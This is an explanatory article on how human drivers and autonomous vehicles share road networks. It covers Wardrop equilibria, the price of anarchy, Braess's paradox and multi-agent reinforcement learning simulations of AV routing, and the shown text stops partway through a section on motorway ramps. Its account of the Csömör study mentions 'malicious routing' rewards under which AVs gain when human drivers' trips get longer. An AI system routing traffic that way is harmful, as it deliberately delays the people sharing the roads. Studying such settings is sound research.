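# Human drivers and autonomous vehicles on the same roads: how the share of automated route choice changes travel times

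## How do drivers spread over a road network when each picks the fastest route?

Mixed traffic is road traffic in which human drivers share the streets with autonomous vehicles (AVs). For travel times, the most important difference between the two is how their routes are chosen. Human drivers rely on experience of past trips, while an algorithm picks the route of an AV. Because every vehicle slows the vehicles around it, these choices partly determine how long everyone's journey takes. Algorithms will make more of them as the automated share (the fraction of vehicles on the network that are AVs) grows. Understanding the effect requires knowing how traffic spreads over the network when people choose all the routes, and transport researchers have had a workable theory of that since the 1950s.

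### Trips, roads and travel times

Planners describe travel demand as a list of origin-destination pairs, each with a number of vehicles per hour, such as from a suburb to a business district. Most pairs have several possible routes, and route choice is the decision, made before departure, about which one to drive. According to Correa and Stier-Moses's *Wardrop Equilibria* (2010), planners take the roads from digital maps and the demand from older trip tables, which they correct with recent traffic counts. They use the resulting model to decide where to build a bridge or how high to set a toll. The traffic researcher Hillel Bar-Gera has reported networks with over a million origin-destination pairs and a billion routes in use, according to IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice*.

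Congestion enters through the travel-time function, a formula that gives the time to cross a road from the number of vehicles on it. The standard one is the BPR function, which takes its name from the US Bureau of Public Roads. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, use it in this general form, here with simpler letters:

t(q) = t₀ × (1 + a × (q/Q)^b)

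Here t₀ is the free-flow time, or the travel time on an empty road, q is the number of vehicles in the period, and Q is the road's capacity. The constants a and b determine how sharply the road slows as it fills; 0.15 and 4 are common choices. The term "capacity" is slightly misleading, since Q is a reference value that q can exceed in the formula. The formula leaves out queues, traffic lights and accidents.

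A small example is enough to work through the whole theory. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, imagine a city on a river, where 1,000 drivers cross every morning by one of two routes. Route A is short and narrow, and route B is long and wide:

- Route A takes 5 × (1 + (q/500)²) minutes.
- Route B takes 15 × (1 + (q/800)²) minutes.

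Route A takes 10 minutes with 500 cars and 25 with all 1,000. The capacities of the two routes add up to 1,300, so the drivers fill 77 per cent of the total. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) call this load moderate in *Social impact of CAVs*, the preprint of the same study.

### User equilibrium

Suppose everyone takes A. The trip takes 25 minutes, while B is empty and would take 15. A driver who tries B arrives about ten minutes sooner and has reason to take it again. Each driver who switches makes A a little faster and B a little slower, until about 755 drivers are on A and 245 on B and both routes take 16.4 minutes. A driver who then switched in either direction would lose about a second, so the traffic stays split this way.

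This pattern is the user equilibrium, in which no single driver can save time by switching routes. In the classic definition, from Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), all the routes that drivers use take the same time, and a single vehicle on any unused route would take longer. A usable route can therefore stay empty. If only 700 people crossed the river, for example, they would all take route A in 14.8 minutes, and nobody would gain by trying B.

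Wardrop thought the pattern a likely one in practice, because traffic should settle down to it as drivers learn. He also admitted that drivers care about the state of the road and the comfort of the drive, and that these were hard to put into a formula. Jamróz and colleagues go further and call exact equilibrium over-optimistic and hardly ever observed. In their simulations every driver has a fixed personal liking for one route or the other, which works like a few minutes added to or taken off the travel time. A standard result, the logit formula, then gives the expected share of drivers on A:

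share on A = e^(−T_A/β) / (e^(−T_A/β) + e^(−T_B/β))

T_A and T_B are the travel times on the two routes, and β measures how much drivers' tastes vary. The result is close to Wardrop's equilibrium when β is near zero, and drivers become almost equally likely to take either route when β is very large.

With their default β of 5 minutes, the formula settles at about 671 drivers on A and 329 on B. The simulated counts may differ because the simulated drivers also learn from day to day and sometimes experiment. Route A then takes 14.0 minutes and route B 17.5, and the gap persists because enough people like B for other reasons. The average trip takes 15.2 minutes, compared with 16.4 in Wardrop's equilibrium, because A is less crowded than it would be if every driver cared only about time. An AV that ignores drivers' other preferences could therefore save time by taking A.

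Wardrop's equilibrium also assumes that each driver is too small to affect the traffic alone. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) proves that, under this assumption, an equilibrium always exists and all equilibria have the same total travel time. Neither result always holds when a few large players must each send a sizeable load down a single path. There can then be several equilibria with very different total travel times or, if the loads are unequal, none at all. The assumption fits a thousand commuters well enough, but not a company that routes a large fleet.

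### The system optimum, and why nobody drives there

Wardrop's second, alternative criterion is to spread traffic so that the average journey time is as low as possible. Traffic researchers call the result the system optimum. At the river crossing, about 597 drivers would take A and travel for 12.1 minutes, while 403 would take B and travel for 18.8 minutes, for an average of 14.8 minutes.

| State of the two-route network | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on B | Mean minutes |
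|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 755 | 16.4 | 245 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Drivers with personal tastes (β = 5) | 671 | 14.0 | 329 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| System optimum | 597 | 12.1 | 403 | 18.8 | 14.8 |

To get from the user equilibrium to the optimum, 158 drivers must switch from A to B. The first to switch loses about one second. The 754 drivers still on A each save nearly two seconds, almost 23 minutes in total, and the 245 already on B lose just under 3 minutes between them. The group saves about 20 minutes overall, but the driver who switched notices only the one-second delay.

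Drivers who move later lose more time, because A gets faster as others leave it. Once all 158 have moved, every driver on B spends 6.7 minutes more than the drivers on A. Any of them can save that time the next morning by returning to A, and if each driver picks the fastest route, they will return one after another until 755 cars are on A again. So the optimum doesn't last even if a city reaches it. It is also unfair, because compared with the user equilibrium, 597 people gain more than four minutes and 403 lose more than two.

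The marginal cost of a vehicle is the extra travel time it imposes on all the others. It equals q × t′(q), the number of vehicles on the road times the slope of the travel-time function. At the user equilibrium, drivers' own times are equal on A and B, but the marginal cost is about 23 minutes on A and 3 on B. Drivers ignore this difference because they count only their own time. Total travel time is lowest when own time plus marginal cost is the same on every route in use, a rule that Roughgarden states for networks of any shape. At the optimum here, the sums are 12.1 + 14.3 on A and 18.8 + 7.6 on B, both 26.4 minutes.

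The rule suggests a remedy that economists have long favoured. If a city charges every driver a toll equal to the marginal cost, selfish drivers will choose the optimal pattern by themselves, as Yi and Wei explain. On the river crossing, the toll would be worth 14.3 minutes of a driver's time on A and 7.6 on B. Only the difference between the tolls affects route choice, so a charge worth 6.7 minutes on A and nothing on B would produce the same pattern. Under the full tolls, each driver's combined cost in time and money rises from the equivalent of 16.4 minutes to 26.4, so drivers come out ahead only if the city returns the money in some form. Another way to reach the optimum is to have some vehicles follow assigned routes, which AVs could do.

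### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of how much better routing could save is the price of anarchy, the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. For the river crossing it is 16.4/14.8, or about 1.11. Ideal routing of every vehicle would therefore cut travel time by a little under 10 per cent, and no routing scheme can do better on the same roads with the same trips. Measured from the 15.2 minutes of the drivers with tastes, the largest possible saving is about 2 per cent. Claims about how much routing will reduce congestion should be checked against a limit of this kind, which depends heavily on the assumptions about human drivers.

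In a textbook example from the economist Arthur Pigou, one unit of traffic chooses between a road that always takes 1 hour and a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic is on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so every driver takes it and spends an hour. Splitting the traffic evenly would cut the average to three quarters of an hour, the lowest possible. The ratio of the two averages, called the price of anarchy, is 4/3.

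Roughgarden shows that this is the worst case for straight-line travel-time functions, since the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any network where each road's time has the form ax + b. The ratio can be higher for steeper functions. If the second road takes x^p hours, it is about 1.6 for p = 2 and 2.2 for p = 4, and it grows without bound as p rises. This happens because a steep road would run almost freely if a few cars left it, but selfish drivers all stay on it. Correa and Stier-Moses point out that the worst case depends on the kind of function and not on the layout of the network, so the worst-case ratio is no higher for a sprawling city than for two parallel roads.

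These are worst cases, and the gap on an ordinary network can be much smaller. In Wardrop's made-up example with three routes, average travel time was only slightly lower under the minimum-average pattern than under the equal-times pattern.

### Braess's paradox

Selfish route choice can also make a new road harmful. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the example in 1968, and Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, translated the article into English. Six units of traffic (say, six thousand cars) go from a to z, and they can go through b or through c. Reading the times as minutes, and with q as the traffic on each road, the roads are:

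- a to b, and c to z: 10 × q. These are short roads that clog quickly.
- b to z, and a to c: 50 + q. These are long roads that hardly clog.

Each route has one road of each kind, so the traffic splits evenly, with three units on each. Every driver spends 30 minutes on the short road and 53 on the long one, for a total of 83 minutes.

The city then builds a link from b to c that takes 10 + q minutes. The first driver to try it goes a–b–c–z, which takes 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes and saves 13 minutes. Others follow, and the short roads fill up because the new route uses both of them. The traffic settles with two units on each of the three routes. The short roads now carry four units and take 40 minutes each, the long roads take 52, and the link takes 12. The old routes take 40 + 52 = 92 minutes, and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Everyone travels nine minutes longer than before the link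 opened, and no driver can save time by switching routes alone.

The link's effect depends on how busy the roads are. With two units of traffic, everyone uses the link and the trip takes 52 minutes instead of 61. With twenty units, the short roads are so full that driving both takes longer than the other routes, so nobody uses the link and it makes no difference. It makes trips longer only at traffic levels in between. Roughgarden gives a simpler version with one unit of traffic and a link that takes no time. Adding the link there raises the trip time from 1.5 to 2, the same 4/3 ratio as on Pigou's roads.

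Similar effects appear to have occurred in cities. Congestion around New York's 42nd Street eased when the city closed it for a day in 1990, and traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway. But closing a road can also change how many people drive, so neither case is a clean test.

The paradox matters for AVs because it shows that coordination can benefit every driver. On the river crossing, reaching the optimum requires 403 people to accept a slower trip than they had, but in Braess's network every driver would save nine minutes if none of them used the link. Braess and colleagues note that central control can benefit even drivers who believe they can find better routes themselves. Whether better routing requires some drivers to accept slower trips therefore depends on the network, and the river crossing is one of the harder cases.

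### What autonomous vehicles can change

AVs can change this in three ways. First, they can take different routes than people would have, which shifts the split between roads but leaves each road's travel-time function the same. Second, they can drive differently, for instance with shorter gaps, which changes the travel-time function. Bamdad Mehrabani, Erdmann and colleagues allow for differences in both driving and route choice in *A multiclass simulation-based dynamic traffic assignment model for mixed traffic flow*. Third, they can change the amount of travel. Correa and Stier-Moses describe models with elastic demand, in which some people take the subway or stay at home when the roads are too slow. In such a model, a faster or more comfortable car trip brings new cars onto the road.

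The three effects are easy to confuse because a simulation that includes all of them produces a single travel time. Jamróz and colleagues isolate the effect of routing by giving their AVs the same driving behaviour as human drivers and, in their main experiments, holding the number of trips fixed.

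## How do simulations turn part of the human drivers into autonomous vehicles?

To isolate the effect of routing, researchers need to compare the same city with human drivers only and with an algorithm choosing some of the routes. No real city can provide this comparison, so they simulate it. In most of the studies, simulated human drivers commute day after day until their route choices settle. The researchers then turn a chosen fraction of these drivers into AVs from one simulated day to the next, a step known as the mutation, and let the traffic settle again.

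### The timeline of an experiment

In Jamróz and colleagues' simulation of the river crossing, none of the 1,000 drivers has any experience on day 1. They all assume the free-flow times, 5 minutes on route A and 15 on route B, and pick at random. With about 500 cars on each route, A takes 10 minutes and B almost 21, so on day 2 most drivers want A. According to the study's formulas, about 840 take it, and the trip takes 19 minutes. Drivers raise their estimates for A after each slow crossing, and those who like B gradually switch to it. This adjustment runs for 100 days, and the average travel times over the next 100 days are the baseline.

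On day 200, the simulation turns some of the human drivers into AVs. Traffic then has 100 days to settle, and the researchers compare travel times on days 301 to 400 with the baseline. The AVs in this study don't need to learn from experience, because one operator directs all of them and knows the travel-time function of each road. Every morning the operator predicts exactly how many human drivers will take roads A and B. It then picks the split of its own vehicles that best serves its goal, from 101 possible splits if it has 100 AVs.

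Nobody can calculate the best choices this way on a real street map with thousands of vehicles and hundreds of routes, so the AVs learn them, usually through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In MARL, many agents learn by trial and error at once, and each one's results depend on what the others do. In each episode, which is one simulated day, an AV picks a route, receives a reward (in the simplest case, its travel time with a minus sign) and adjusts its later choices.

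Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, apply this to the German city of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 vehicles, 306 origin-destination pairs and four routes for each pair. Human drivers learn for 300 days, and the AVs then train for 10,000 days. The AVs stop learning for a final test phase of 100 days. Because the AVs take many slow routes during training, only the test phase shows how well their final routing works.

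Three comparisons of travel times are easy to mix up. Jamróz and colleagues divide the old travel time of human drivers by the new travel time of AVs to find out whether switching saved time. Dividing the old human time by the new human time shows whether the people who kept driving now have shorter trips. The third ratio compares the travel times of humans and AVs after the mutation. AVs can be faster than humans at that point even if everyone's trip has become longer, so an "AV advantage" alone doesn't mean that automated routing has saved anyone time.

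### How the simulated drivers learn

Each simulated human driver keeps an estimate of the travel time on every route. After a trip, the driver updates the estimate for the route just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest travel time

The learning rate α determines how much the latest trip counts, and Jamróz and colleagues set it to 0.2. If a driver expects 14 minutes on A and 17.5 on B, and one morning A takes 19 minutes, the new estimate for A is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 19 = 15 minutes. The estimate for B stays at 17.5 because the driver learned nothing about B that day. A driver with no personal preference for either route would need six such mornings in a row before B looked faster. Each further trip on A cuts the weight of earlier trips by 20 per cent, so after ten more trips the bad morning accounts for about 2 per cent of the estimate.

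The logit formula from the previous section turns estimates into choices. With β = 5 minutes, the bad morning lowers the probability of taking A from 67 to 62 per cent:

share on A = e^(−15/5) / (e^(−15/5) + e^(−17.5/5)) = 0.62

Researchers apply the formula in two ways. In the river-crossing study, each driver has fixed tastes and takes the route with the best combination of estimated time and taste, except on one day in ten, when the choice is random. The formula then describes the population as a whole, and mostly the same people take B every morning.

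*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Hungarian town of Csömör. Every driver draws a route at random each day with the logit probabilities, and drivers differ in their learning rate and in how strongly they react to time differences. The number of cars on each route may be similar under both methods, but with daily draws the drivers on each route change from day to day, which makes individual drivers harder to predict.

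### What the mutation changes

When a simulation replaces a human driver with an AV, the AV keeps that driver's origin, destination, departure time, available routes and driving behaviour. The simulation changes its decision rule, its information, its goal and, in some studies, how much it coordinates with other vehicles.

The new decision rule is either a calculation, as at the river crossing, or a learned policy that chooses a route based on what the AV observes. In Csömör, the policy is a neural network trained to predict the reward of each route.

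AVs also have better information than human drivers. A simulated human driver knows only the travel times of past trips. The operator at the river crossing knows everything, while learning AVs know less. Before choosing a route, an AV in Csömör receives separate counts of the AVs and human drivers with the same origin and destination that recently took each route that day. In the Ingolstadt simulations, AVs get an estimate of each route's travel time based on vehicles that left earlier on the same trip.

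How much this helps depends on how many vehicles make the same trip. Psarou and colleagues also simulate the French town of Provins, where 523 vehicles have 517 different origin-destination pairs. At most six of them can learn from an earlier vehicle on the same trip that day, so nearly all of the AVs' advantage must come from their training.

Researchers set the AVs' goal through the reward. In the Csömör study, the reward is a weighted sum of four travel times: the AV's own, the average for AVs, the average for human drivers and the average for everyone. Individually selfish routing puts all the weight on the AV's own time, and system-minded routing puts it all on the average for everyone. Malicious routing gives the human drivers' time a negative weight, so the AV's reward rises when their trips get longer. Three more settings mix these aims, and one of them rewards the AV for a short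 trip of its own and long trips by human drivers.

The studies differ most in how their AVs coordinate. At the river crossing, a single operator assigns routes to all the AVs and can give some a slower trip to speed up the others. The Csömör AVs share a type of goal, but each learns to maximize its own reward and they don't communicate. The Ingolstadt AVs also learn independently. Results for centrally assigned AVs therefore may not hold for independent learners, or the reverse, even when the automated share is the same and both nominally have the same selfish goal.

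### The software

Most of the learning studies use Simulation of Urban MObility (SUMO), an open-source traffic simulator that models each vehicle separately. A standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, determines how each car follows the one ahead. Travel times therefore result from simulated queues and junctions, whereas the river-crossing study calculates them with a BPR-type function.

The traffic simulator SUMO doesn't choose the drivers' routes. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package that adds route choice. The user supplies a street network and a list of trips, and a separate tool generates a few possible routes for each trip. On each simulated day, the vehicles choose their routes in order of departure, SUMO returns the travel times, and the drivers update their estimates. A single command turns some of the human drivers into autonomous vehicles,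 which can then be trained with standard multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms. No vehicle can change its route during the trip.

The package includes eleven networks, three models of human learning and six AV goals, and users can add their own models. Fixing the random seed makes a run exactly repeatable for every vehicle. In the example runs, the human drivers learn for 100 days before the mutation turns some of them into AVs.

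PARCOUR, the program behind the Csömör study, does much the same work with SUMO. It divides an experiment into phases whose number, length and events the user can set. The Csömör experiment has three:

- In Settle, 1,200 human drivers learn for 1,000 days.
- In Shock, about a third of them become AVs and train for 3,000 days, while the human drivers stop learning.
- In Adapt, both groups learn side by side for another 2,000 days.

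*Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (URB), by Akman, Psarou and colleagues, provides a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare algorithms. It includes 29 networks based on real places, each with realistic travel demand, and simple baseline methods for comparison. In the main task, human drivers learn for 200 simulated days, then 40 per cent switch to AVs, which train for 6,000 days before a 100-day test.

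All three programs and the river-crossing study come from one research group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. The group's EU-funded project, COeXISTENCE, uses MARL to study how human drivers and AVs compete for road space, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, a project report on CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The shared toolkit makes the results easy to compare, but studies that reach the same finding may also share the same flaw, especially in how they model human drivers.

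### Frozen and adapting drivers

After the mutation, researchers can let the human drivers keep learning or freeze them. Frozen drivers still commute, and their choices can vary at random from day to day, but they no longer learn from experience. In the Ingolstadt simulations, for example, the human drivers choose routes using the probabilities they had learned by day 300, even if a route has since become slower. This keeps the human drivers' behavior stable while the AVs train.

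| Study | Vehicles | Human days before the mutation | Days for the AVs to settle or train | Human drivers after the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamróz and colleagues, river crossing | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | Keep learning |
| Akman and colleagues, Csömör | 1,200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Frozen for 3,000 days, then learn again |
| Psarou and colleagues, Ingolstadt | 1,035 | 300 | 10,000 | Frozen |

Freezing the human drivers' route choices can distort the results considerably, and even change whether the AVs gain or lose time. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 drivers at the river crossing become AVs and all of them take route A. If the other 800 stick to their old habits, about 737 cars use A and the trip there takes 15.9 minutes, compared with an average of 15.2 minutes before. The average human trip gets almost a minute longer. If the humans can adapt, the logit formula moves about 40 of them to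 B. Route A then takes 14.7 minutes, so the AVs are faster than the old average, and the human drivers lose only half as much time.

Human drivers who adapt can also make traffic worse. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulate 22 vehicles on two routes that meet at a junction, a network with one good and one bad equilibrium. In one variant, human drivers switch to the other route with a probability of 10 per cent. Traffic can then shift from the good equilibrium to the bad one, where everybody's trip takes longer. Freezing the drivers rules this out, so nobody can know in advance whether freezing them makes AVs look better or worse.

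### Sudden and gradual change

Switching 40 per cent of drivers overnight allows a clean comparison, but it won't happen in a real city. Jamróz and colleagues also test a version in which everyone may change between driving and riding in an AV after the mutation. People compare the travel times they expect from the two options and switch only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Because AV passengers don't have to drive, the model can multiply their travel time by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, a 20-minute ride counts as 16 minutes. The automated share is then an outcome of the simulation, and it depended only weakly on the starting share.

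In later models, drivers no longer all value AVs equally. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) gives drivers different attitudes towards AVs and studies which routes an operator would offer to attract them. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) simulates 200 drivers whose discount factors average 0.7 and vary by driver and by fleet.

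There is little evidence on how people make this choice, and Jamróz and colleagues call switching behaviour poorly understood. *Coordination behavior in travel mode choice* (Zhang, Hess and Hancock, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between an AV and a human-driven car, in a game where AV use benefited others and human driving harmed them. After each round, some participants learned the payoffs of all options and others learned the payoffs of only some. Results from such experiments could replace the assumed thresholds and discount factors, although they test the choice of vehicle and not of route.

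### Virtual days and real days

At 250 commutes a year, the 10,000 training days of the Ingolstadt simulations correspond to 40 years. If a company trains its AVs in a simulator before putting them on the road, the city experiences only the test phase. If the AVs learn on real streets, people also experience the slow trips during training. In the Csömör experiment, the Shock phase represents training in a simulator, and the Adapt phase represents further learning in the city, where human drivers respond.

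Psarou and colleagues (2025) doubt that virtual training can be enough, because simulators simplify too much. Real traffic includes accidents and other rare events. People change their departure times, stay at home or go somewhere else, while a simulated commuter makes the same trip every day. A real network also offers far more routes than the two to four that a simulated driver usually has.

Psarou (2026) reports in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when departure times varied and human drivers adapted, the AVs failed to find the best routes even on the small two-route network. Training in a simulator that leaves out these conditions may therefore make the task look easier than it is.

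### How realistic are the simulated drivers?

The learning rule has long been used in transport research, and it is plausible that people remember how long trips took and give recent ones more weight. The parameter values have less support. Jamróz and colleagues describe 0.2 as a typical learning rate and choose settings at which the simulated traffic stays stable. For convenience, they use the statistical distribution that leads to the logit formula, and they found similar results with a normal distribution. The Csömör study draws its drivers' sensitivity to travel time at random from a set range. None of these values was estimated from recorded trips of the city's drivers.

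The model also leaves out habit, as Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge, although its learning rule produces similar behavior. If an accident makes a trip on B take 40 minutes, a driver who expected 17.5 now expects 22, and this estimate stays until the driver tries B again. At the river crossing, a driver who prefers A tries B by chance on about one day in twenty. The model's drivers avoid B because their estimate is too high, and correct information would bring them back at once. A habitual driver might keep to the old route even after hearing that the other one is faster.

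The simulated drivers are also too sensitive. Apart from their random trials, they'll change route to save one second. Psarou and colleagues cite research on an indifference band, a range of time differences too small for drivers to notice or act on. Within that band, real drivers would keep their route, and a few badly routed AVs would not affect their choices.

Many drivers can use navigation apps to look up current travel times on every route before they leave, but the simulated drivers learn only from their own trips. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may be better informed than their simulated ones, and they mention an alternative rule in which drivers update their estimates for all routes every day. Better-informed human drivers would reduce the AVs' advantage, but it is unclear by how much, because none of these simulations includes a group of drivers who follow an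 app.

Psarou, Akman and colleagues write in the 2026 version of their position paper, *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, that no accurate models of human routing behaviour exist and that drivers will adapt to AVs in unpredictable ways. When Jamróz and colleagues varied β, the spread of drivers' tastes, a selfish fleet gained most where tastes differed widely, while human drivers did best where tastes differed little and the fleet was large. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, therefore depends on β, which nobody has measured for the city in question.

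## What share of autonomous vehicles does theory say is needed to change travel times?

Equilibrium theory leaves out the day-to-day learning that the simulations model. It describes only the traffic pattern once human drivers and AVs have all stopped changing routes, so a formula can give the effect of each automated share. On the river crossing, AVs change nothing until they make up about a quarter of the traffic, and a share of about 40 per cent is enough to reach the system optimum. Neither figure applies to other networks. On some, the first AVs shorten the average trip, and on a few they lengthen it.

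### The mixed equilibrium

In a mixed equilibrium, no human driver can save time by switching routes alone, and no AV can get closer to its goal by doing so. For human drivers, this is Wardrop's condition of equal travel times. System-minded AVs compare how much one more vehicle on each route adds to everybody's total travel time. On a road with q vehicles, that is the vehicle's own time plus its marginal cost:

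t(q) + q × t′(q)

All the routes that AVs use have the same sum of these amounts, and no other route has a lower one. Yi and Wei show that at least one such equilibrium exists for any number of origin-destination pairs, provided that travel times change smoothly with traffic and never fall as a road fills. They also prove that each road can have only one total number of vehicles at equilibrium if all the travel-time functions have the form k × qⁿ + b with the same exponent n, as BPR functions usually do. The number of AVs on each road can still vary. On two identical parallel roads, for example, the AVs could all be on one road or spread over both.

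Individually selfish AVs, like human drivers, choose routes by comparing travel times. If human drivers are already at the user equilibrium, a selfish AV that takes over one of their trips cannot find a faster route, even with perfect information. Traffic is then the same whether selfish AVs make 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the trips. AVs can change total travel time from this equilibrium only if some of them take a route that is slower for their own passengers. Selfish AVs save time in the simulations because the simulated people have personal preferences and imperfect knowledge, which leave one route faster than the other.

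### The river crossing with system-minded AVs

At the user equilibrium of the river crossing, 755 vehicles take route A, 245 take route B, and both trips last 16.4 minutes. An extra vehicle on A adds 39.2 minutes to total travel time, while one on B adds only 19.2 minutes, so AVs routed to minimize total travel time all take B.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 drivers become AVs, drawn from the two routes in proportion to the number of drivers on each, so that about 76 of them used to take A. When those 76 move to B, the trip on A drops to 14.2 minutes and the trip on B rises to 17.4. The average falls to 15.3 minutes, more than a minute less than before. But the trip on B now takes about three minutes longer than the trip on A, so human drivers on B start to switch. Once 76 of them have switched, the split is again 755 to 245 and every trip takes 16.4 minutes, as it did before the AVs were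 introduced. Route B now carries all 100 AVs and 145 human drivers.

As long as some human drivers use each road, the two travel times must be equal, and they are equal only when 755 vehicles take road A and 245 take road B. AVs can change the travel times only by filling one road until no human driver is left on it to switch. Road B is easier to fill because it needs only 245 AVs, or 24.5 per cent of the traffic. Below that share, no AV strategy, even a malicious one, can change anyone's travel time.

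Above this threshold, AVs begin to change travel times. With 300 AVs, all the AVs take B and all 700 human drivers take A. The trip takes 14.8 minutes on A and 17.1 on B, an average of 15.5. No human driver wants to move to B, and an AV that moved back to A would add 13 minutes to the total travel time. Each additional AV moves one more car from A to B until 403 AVs, or 40.3 per cent of cars, are on B. This is the system optimum, with an average of 14.8 minutes. Any further AVs take A, and the total no longer changes.

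On two parallel roads, the first threshold is the share of traffic that the underused road carries at the user equilibrium, and the second is the share it carries at the optimum. Both therefore depend on how many people cross. If only 700 people cross, nobody uses B at the user equilibrium, so the first AV already helps, and reaching the optimum takes 32 per cent AVs. With 1,300 people, AVs have no effect below 34 per cent and reach the optimum at 43 per cent.

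Pigou's two roads from the first section are another case in which even the first AV shortens the average trip, since selfish drivers all avoid the hour-long road. *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019) gives the result when a central planner routes part of the traffic. With 10 per cent of the vehicles under the planner's control, the average trip drops from 60 minutes to 54.6, and with half of them it reaches the optimum of 45. The passengers sent to the hour-long road are no worse off, since their trip took an hour before.

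### A fleet that minimises its own travel time

System-minded AVs are a demanding assumption, because a company would have to accept longer trips for its passengers to help other road users. If one operator instead uses fleet-selfish routing, it minimises the total travel time of its own vehicles. For each road, the operator counts a vehicle's own travel time plus the delay it causes to the rest of the fleet, f × t′(q), where f is the number of fleet vehicles on the road. It treats the number of human drivers on each road as fixed.

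This operator also sends many vehicles to B. An extra car delays the others much more on A, so a fleet of 200 would have 55 vehicles on A and 145 on B. Human drivers take the free space on A as before, and every trip still takes 16.4 minutes. Travel times change only when the operator wants more than 245 vehicles on B, which happens once the fleet has 338 vehicles, about 34 per cent of the traffic.

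| Automated share (%) | Mean of all trips, system-minded AVs | Mean of all trips, fleet-selfish AVs | Human drivers beside the fleet-selfish AVs | Fleet-selfish AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 30 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 40 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| 75 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 14.8 | – | 14.8 |

With 500 vehicles, the operator puts 209 on A and 291 on B. The trip takes 15.0 minutes on A and 17.0 minutes on B. Compared with the user equilibrium, the fleet saves an average of 14 seconds per trip, while each human driver saves 1.4 minutes. The human drivers gain more because they are all on A, where trips get shorter with every fleet vehicle that moves to B, and only fleet vehicles make the longer trip on B.

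Fleet-selfish routing therefore moves traffic toward the lowest total delay here, though more slowly than system-minded routing. In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang prove a related result: if several operators divide the traffic among themselves and each minimises the total delay of its own vehicles, the overall delay is never higher than at the user equilibrium. Their proof covers trips between one origin and one destination on a series-parallel network, which can be built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The river crossing is the simplest example. Braess's network with its extra link is not series-parallel, so the proof does not cover it.

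### Who moves first?

So far, each side has taken the other's routes as given, and traffic has settled when neither wanted to change. Game theorists call this a simultaneous game. An operator could instead commit to a routing plan first, knowing how human drivers will react. Transport researchers call this leader-and-follower game Stackelberg routing, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

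The operator in the simulations by Jamróz and colleagues knows each morning's human choices in advance but does not plan for how those drivers will react the next day, so it is not such a leader. If the traffic settles, the operator's split and the human split are best responses to each other, which is the condition for a simultaneous equilibrium.

On the river crossing, it makes no difference whether a system-minded or fleet-selfish operator moves first. Below the thresholds, the operator can foresee that human drivers will react and undo its plan. Above them, all the human drivers are on A and don't respond to small changes, so the operator picks the same split as it would if it didn't move first. Central control alone doesn't help either. Yi and Wei prove that when travel-time functions are straight or curve upwards, one controller routing all the system-minded AVs reaches the same simultaneous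 equilibria as AVs that each decide alone.

On more complicated networks, an operator has an advantage if it chooses its vehicles' routes before human drivers choose theirs. It can always give its vehicles the same mix of routes as the drivers they replaced, which leaves the remaining drivers no reason to change and keeps total travel time the same. An operator that aims to minimize total travel time and correctly predicts how drivers will react will depart from this plan only for a better one, so it never makes total travel time worse. This requires a good model of the whole network and its drivers, and the operator's vehicles must have access to the same roads.

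Roughgarden showed in the early 2000s that finding the best plan is NP-hard, even for parallel roads where travel times rise linearly with traffic. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. He also gave a simple rule for parallel roads, with a performance guarantee. The operator calculates the system optimum for all vehicles and ranks the roads by their travel time in that optimum. It then fills the roads with its own vehicles, slowest road first, until it runs out. Human drivers choose among the places that remain. On the river crossing, the rule sends the AVs to B, which is their best option.

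If the operator controls a fraction s of the traffic, Roughgarden's rule keeps total travel time to at most 1/s times the optimum for any travel-time functions, and at most 4/(3 + s) times for straight-line functions. With 30 per cent AVs, those limits are 3.3 and 1.21. Without any control, total travel time can be arbitrarily many times the optimum on roads where travel time rises steeply with traffic, so even the first limit is an improvement. Both limits are for the worst network of each kind. On the river crossing, total travel time with 30 per cent AVs is only about 1.05 times the optimum.

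### The same thresholds at a motorway ramp

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, find a similar pattern when vehicles choose lanes rather than routes. They study a weaving ramp, a short stretch of motorway where entering and leaving vehicles cross paths. Through traffic in the lane next to the ramp can stay there among the merging cars or move to the inner lane. In the cases they examine, too many drivers move over because they ignore the delay they cause to others.

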